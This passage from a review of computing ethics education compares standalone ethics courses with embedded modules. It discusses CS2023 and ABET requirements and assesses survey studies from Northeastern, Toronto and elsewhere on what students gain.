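Dougherty's finding seems to contradict Grosz and colleagues, who report modules in theoretical computer science, but they mostly differ in how they define the term. Dougherty means courses with a substantial amount of automata theory, formal languages, computability or complexity, which deal with what computers can and can't do in principle. Researchers usually use the term more broadly, to include algorithms and cryptography, and Harvard has modules in both. Salil Vadhan's algorithms course, for example, is theory in the broad sense but not in Dougherty's. Dougherty's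 finding is therefore about one standard course, and it would be wrong to conclude that Harvard's program avoids mathematical subjects.

Dougherty also notes that Fiesler and colleagues' collection has no theory syllabi. This adds little, because they were collecting ethics courses.

His suggestions for filling the gap would take little time. One is to stop for 10 to 15 minutes after proving a major theorem and ask what it means for real systems. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavior. After the proof, students could look for companies whose claims about checking software would require such an algorithm. Another builds on reductions, in which students transform one problem into another. A company that screens job applicants with a classifier is in effect treating hiring as a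 classification problem, and students would write a short comment on what that translation loses.

This kind of teaching needs no philosopher and hardly any class time, but that also makes it much less substantial than a Harvard module. Dougherty says he defends the idea with argument rather than data, and he lists as an open question whether students use it in later courses.

### What the guidelines and the accreditor require

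US departments get their main outside guidance from the professional societies, which publish advisory curriculum guidelines, and from ABET, which accredits computing programs. Both want students to learn ethics, but neither requires a particular format.

The current guidelines are *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), usually called CS2023. They divide the subject into 17 areas, one of which is Society, Ethics, and the Profession. The table of hours in the *Body of Knowledge* gives this area 18 hours of material that every graduate should know, which is about 7% of the total and more than the 12 hours for artificial intelligence. At two hours per course, covering the 18 hours would take modules in nine courses.

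But 12 of the other 16 areas in CS2023 also have their own unit on ethics, society or sustainability. Networking has none, and neither does software engineering, which is odd given how many graduates become software engineers. Algorithmic Foundations, which includes complexity and formal languages, does have one, so Dougherty's complaint that CS2023 offers no specific guidance for theory courses seems too strong. The sample courses include ethics as well. For example, a suggested computer graphics course spends 3 of its 33 hours on professional ethics and on diversity and accessibility.

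Kumar and colleagues go furthest in the artificial intelligence chapter, where they advise teaching ethics alongside the technical methods "rather than covering ethics in a separate, dedicated class session". In their example, students apply decision trees to a land use problem and then assess the social and environmental consequences. Taken literally, this is also advice against many ethics modules, since a visiting philosopher usually teaches ethics in a separate session. It fits better with modules that include the ethical question in the design task.

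For the curriculum as a whole, the societies favor combining formats. ACM's *SEP* (2022), a draft of the ethics chapter, left the choice to educators but suggested that one required course plus material in technical courses was "perhaps best". According to Weichert and colleagues, the final version recommends using standalone courses, embedding and capstone projects together. *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 318 US computing educators and found that most wanted both standalone courses and embedding.

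ABET has more power because a program that fails its criteria can lose accreditation. Under ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, graduates must be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". The curriculum must also cover the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society. The 2023–24 version, which Weichert and colleagues quote, also named diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the principles, but the current one does not.

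ABET states that its requirements "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses". A department can therefore satisfy them with a standalone course, embedded modules or both. It must still assess whether students achieve the required outcomes, so the practical motive Quinn found for creating a separate course probably still applies. Weichert and colleagues suggest that ABET consider an explicit requirement for ethics content, like its existing one for algorithms.

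In October 2025, ABET proposed criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence that list "Ethics and responsible AI" among the fundamental topics. A broader proposal in July 2026 would require all accredited computing programs to cover the responsible use of AI, according to CSAB (2026), the lead society for ABET's computer science criteria. ABET will not take final action on the broader proposal until fall 2027, and departments could still teach the topic through embedded modules or a standalone course.

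## What studies of students have found

Most researchers who test ethics teaching ask students to rate their own attitudes or their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can recognize and handle ethical problems. These surveys cost little and take a few minutes of class. But students' confidence doesn't necessarily reflect their competence, and some students will give the answers they think their teacher wants. The better studies try to detect these problems with a comparison group or with a question whose answer the teaching shouldn't affect.

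### Northeastern's before-and-after study

Kopec and colleagues surveyed students before and after Northeastern's modules in fall 2021. They registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding responses in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever results looked best. Of the 416 individual students enrolled, more than three quarters answered each survey, but only 189 gave usable responses to both. Others had answered too quickly, attended no sessions or filled in surveys for several courses. The students who remained were probably more conscientious than average.

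Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team hoped that agreement would fall for the statement about the law and rise for the other three about technology.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Before | After | Already gave the best answer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 25% |
| The moral implications of each design choice matter | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% |
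| Any design choice the law fully permits is moral | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50% |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61% |
| Check: before enrolling, I was sure I only wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | |

Agreement with the check statement, about how sure students were of their major before they enrolled, rose by 0.08, although a module can't change how sure they had been. Agreement that moral implications matter rose by the same amount, so that gain could easily be noise or a general drift toward agreeing. The 0.34 rise for the statement about values in design is much harder to explain that way. Agreement with the statement about the law fell by 0.19, whereas a drift toward agreeing would have raised it. Only the changes for values in design and the law stayed statistically significant when Kopec and colleagues compared each change with the change in the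 check statement.

The other two statements had little room to improve. Agreement that moral implications matter could rise by at most 0.43 points, and it rose by about a fifth of that. Agreement with the check statement rose by only 6% of its possible increase. The modules may have had an effect here that the survey couldn't separate from noise. Kopec and colleagues suggest that a seven-point scale might have shown more, though no scale could show that a module taught students something they already firmly believed.

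The biggest gain may also partly reflect new vocabulary. The modules teach that design is "value laden", and a student who didn't know the phrase could reasonably have chosen the middle option at the start. Learning what the phrase means is a smaller achievement than a change of moral outlook.

After the modules, students also rated what they had gained. The averages were 4.13 for noticing ethical implications, 4.23 for appreciating the range of ethical concerns, 4.03 for motivation to address them and 3.88 for being able to find help. The average was only 2.58 for whether the module had improved their programming. Kopec and colleagues conclude that students weren't just giving the researchers the answers they wanted. The low programming rating is evidence that students didn't agree with everything, but they may still have been polite, since they could guess that people running an ethics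 module hope it helped with ethics and don't expect it to help with programming.

### Toronto's studies of repeated modules

In winter 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto added two ethics modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to an early programming course for computer science majors. Students argued for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy, so that nobody had to defend a personal opinion. Students in a different early programming course, which had no modules, served as a comparison group. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, with a maximum total score of 42.

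Somerset's *Notes on*, a summary of the 2022 paper, gives the scores. They rose from 28.14 to 32.39 among the 217 students with modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 among the 624 without. The difference between the gains is 3.9 points, or nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two modules. In *Publications and Presentations*, the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative describes the result as evidence that "even a modest intervention can have a positive impact".

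This is stronger evidence than Northeastern's because the comparison group makes it unlikely that the news, or practice with the survey, caused most of the gain. But Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the courses at random. Women made up 38% of the comparison group and 24% of the group with modules, and students who were the first in their family to attend college made up 15% and 6%, respectively. These differences are less worrying because the two groups had nearly equal starting scores. The larger limitation is that all six questions ask students about themselves, so the study doesn't show that they got better at analyzing a new case.

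Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, then studied students who took modules in several courses. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) summarize the main results in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*. Students again gained from a first module, but taking several in one semester did not raise their confidence any further. Scores fell between semesters, and modules in later semesters brought them back to their original level.

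Grosz and colleagues expected the effects of Harvard's modules to compound, but these results count against that, at least for interest and confidence. At Toronto, a later module seems to restore students' interest and confidence after they fade rather than raise them further. Students' skill at ethical reasoning could still build up over several modules, but this survey would not show it. The result is encouraging for departments with little money, since Horton and colleagues suggest that a modest number of modules, spread over the degree, may be enough to sustain students' attitudes. But the modules end at graduation, and if confidence drops between two semesters, it presumably drops further over several years in a job where nobody raises ethics.

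In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied students on industrial and research work placements. They asked whether modules lead students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether students recognize ethical issues better at work, and whether they feel that the modules helped them deal with those issues. They conclude that modules "can indeed" have such effects, but that the question needs further assessment. Of the Toronto studies, this one comes closest to testing whether students apply what they learned outside the classroom. It still relies partly on students' own accounts of what helped them, and a student on a short placement may have little power to act on an ethical concern.

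### People who have taken an ethics course

The evidence on standalone courses includes a survey by Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), reported in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. They recruited computing students and professionals in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They mainly wanted to build a reliable questionnaire, because most earlier researchers had written their own questions for each module or course. Of the roughly 470 people they asked, 62% said they had completed a computing ethics or professionalism course.

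The table compares people who said yes with people who said no, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were still students. The last column converts the published coefficients into points on the survey's six-point scale.

| Measure | Standardized coefficient | Approximate difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in handling ethical issues | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Belief that workplaces respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 | 0.6 |
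| Belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Support for ethics in software engineers' training | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Concern for marginalized groups' perspectives | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.2 |
| Support for technical training | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.0 |

The third row covers statements such as "Computing technologies benefit everyone equally" and the claim that a big enough dataset overcomes any bias. Most ethics teachers would want students to reject these, yet people who had taken a course agreed with them more. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may accidentally present ethical problems as technical puzzles. A module could do the same, especially if it ends with students designing a fix. Northeastern's modules try to teach the opposite, but students' agreement that designers need experts from a range of disciplines changed less than any other result there.

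It's also unclear whether the second row is a good result. An engineer who believes that workplaces respond to ethical concerns may be more willing to raise one, or may be naive about employers. People who held this belief more strongly also tended to have more faith in technology (a correlation of 0.44), so general optimism could explain part of both results. A habit of agreeing with everything is less likely to explain them, because people who had taken a course did not rate technical training any higher.

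Padiyath and colleagues write that ethics education "is developing the very traits" that ethical practice requires. That claim is too strong for a survey that questioned each person only once. People who were already confident about ethics may have been more likely to choose an ethics elective, and the survey didn't separate electives from required courses. Universities that require an ethics course may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

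The survey can't compare the formats either. Respondents reported only whether they had taken a course, so those who said no could include graduates of degrees with many modules. Padiyath and colleagues also suspect that some people said yes because of brief modules on professionalism. If so, both groups may contain people who had modules, and the differences in the table don't isolate the effect of a standalone course.

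There is a little evidence on how students in a standalone course reason. Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Hedayati-Mehdiabadi gave students in a computing ethics course hypothetical decisions, such as whether to deliver software that might have bugs in order to meet a deadline. Few referred to the ethical theories they had learned. A person can reason well without naming a theory, but the result is disappointing if one of the main advantages of a full course is that it has time for theory.

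### How students choose jobs

A job search shows more than a hypothetical case because the student has something to lose. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. To avoid putting respondents on guard, they asked about ethical concerns only after asking which companies respondents had applied to and how they ranked various considerations.

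| Consideration | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations. A student who ranks them low could still refuse to work for a particular company. The survey tested this more directly by telling respondents when they had applied to a company involved in an activity they had expressed concern about. Only 55% of these respondents then said they were less likely to apply there.

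Many respondents blamed the job market, and one said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Others wanted the pay and prestige of a large company, or argued that someone else would do the work anyway. Students who blame the job market may already see the ethical problem well, so more ethics teaching, in either format, wouldn't do much for those who think they have no other offer.

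Abdalla and colleagues found that, on several issues, respondents greatly underestimated how much other people in computing cared. For example, 22% had a strong concern about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought the field in general felt this way. A class discussion could correct this, and students who know that others share a concern may find it easier to raise at work.

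The survey does not show that ethics teaching failed. Nearly all the respondents whose degrees Abdalla and colleagues checked had been taught some ethics, so there is no untaught group to compare them with, and ethical concerns might have ranked even lower without that teaching. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers.

The overall ranking also cannot show which format is better. Abdalla and colleagues found that 56% of the institutions they checked required a standalone course and nearly all the rest had mandatory modules, but the schools also differ in other ways that affect job searches. At Toronto and Waterloo, 83% of respondents had applied to at least one of five big technology companies, compared with 40% at Queen's University. Those companies recruit heavily at Toronto and Waterloo, so it would be unreasonable to blame Toronto's large module program for the difference.

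### Direct comparisons of the formats

No study in computing appears to have measured the same outcomes in students who took a standalone course and students who had modules. Kopec and colleagues call it an open question whether standalone courses do better.

The closest substitute is a study from engineering and science. *The Effectiveness of Ethics Education* (May and Luth, 2012) surveyed students at three universities in the American Midwest at the start and end of a semester. Some took a standalone ethics course, some took a technical course that included ethics, and some had no ethics teaching that semester. May and Luth expected the standalone courses to do best because they give students more time and practice. The table shows end-of-semester scores, adjusted for starting scores and other differences between students.

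| Measure | No ethics | Modules | Standalone course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in handling ethical problems (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Taking other people's perspectives (1–7) | 4.96 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Moral courage (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Moral reasoning test | 42.51 | 42.94 | 40.84 |
| Research ethics test (out of 30) | 15.55 | 14.47 | 16.36 |

Students taught in either format did better than students with no ethics teaching on the first three measures, and neither format did significantly better than the other on any of them. But the samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a sizable difference between the formats, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. Only 32 students with modules and 27 in standalone courses completed the confidence measure. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between the formats is about 0.24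 points, compared with a gain of 0.34 over no ethics teaching.

The standalone courses were also weak examples of the format. Departments gave them only one or two credit hours, some relied heavily on guest speakers, and others ran online. By contrast, instructors planned the modules in a five-day workshop with help from specialists. Students in the standalone courses did not report significantly more ethical decision-making in their coursework than students with modules did. The study therefore provides little evidence about a full course like Quinn's, with its role-plays and long term paper. Two thirds of the students were also in graduate or professional programs, whereas most computing modules are for undergraduates.

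Students rated themselves as more confident, more courageous and better at seeing other points of view, but they did no better on the two tests in the last two rows of the table, which should worry supporters of both formats. May and Luth reasonably suggest that neither test matched what many of these students had studied, because the reasoning test uses general social problems rather than engineering ones and the research ethics test leans toward biomedical research. Still, the computing surveys from Northeastern and Toronto relied on the same kind of self-rating that improved here, and they included no test. Self-ratings do have some value, since May and Luth cite earlier work in which people with more confidence of this kind also got better ratings from others for ethical behavior at work.

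May and Luth found that standalone ethics courses did about as well as modules. They stopped measuring near the end of the semester, so they couldn't tell whether either effect lasted. Kopec and colleagues cited the study in an earlier draft of their paper for the claim that one-off ethics courses, disconnected from the rest of the curriculum, are unlikely to have lasting effects, but the study doesn't support that claim.

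May and Luth had expected a different result partly because a 2009 meta-analysis of ethics teaching for scientists, by Antes and colleagues, found that standalone courses were more effective overall than ethics teaching embedded in an existing course. This is the most direct evidence in favor of standalone courses, but it comes from medicine, health and psychology. Students in those fields learn about the treatment of patients and research subjects, and their professions may give ethics more prominence than software companies do. The comparison also doesn't separate the format from the number of hours, so the advantage could come simply from more teaching. Antes and colleagues found smaller effects in the more rigorous studies, which suggests that simple before-and-after surveys in computing may overstate the benefits too.

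Medical educators have studied ethics teaching for longer, but they have not settled how best to do it. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of ethics teaching for medical students and doctors. Participants improved significantly on at least one measure in 19 of them, but the studies were too different to combine, and no teaching method stood out. The review compared lectures, case discussions and role-play rather than separate and integrated courses. Only five studies described random assignment. Eight followed participants for months or years afterwards. The benefit lasted in four of these and disappeared in three, and the results were mixed in one.
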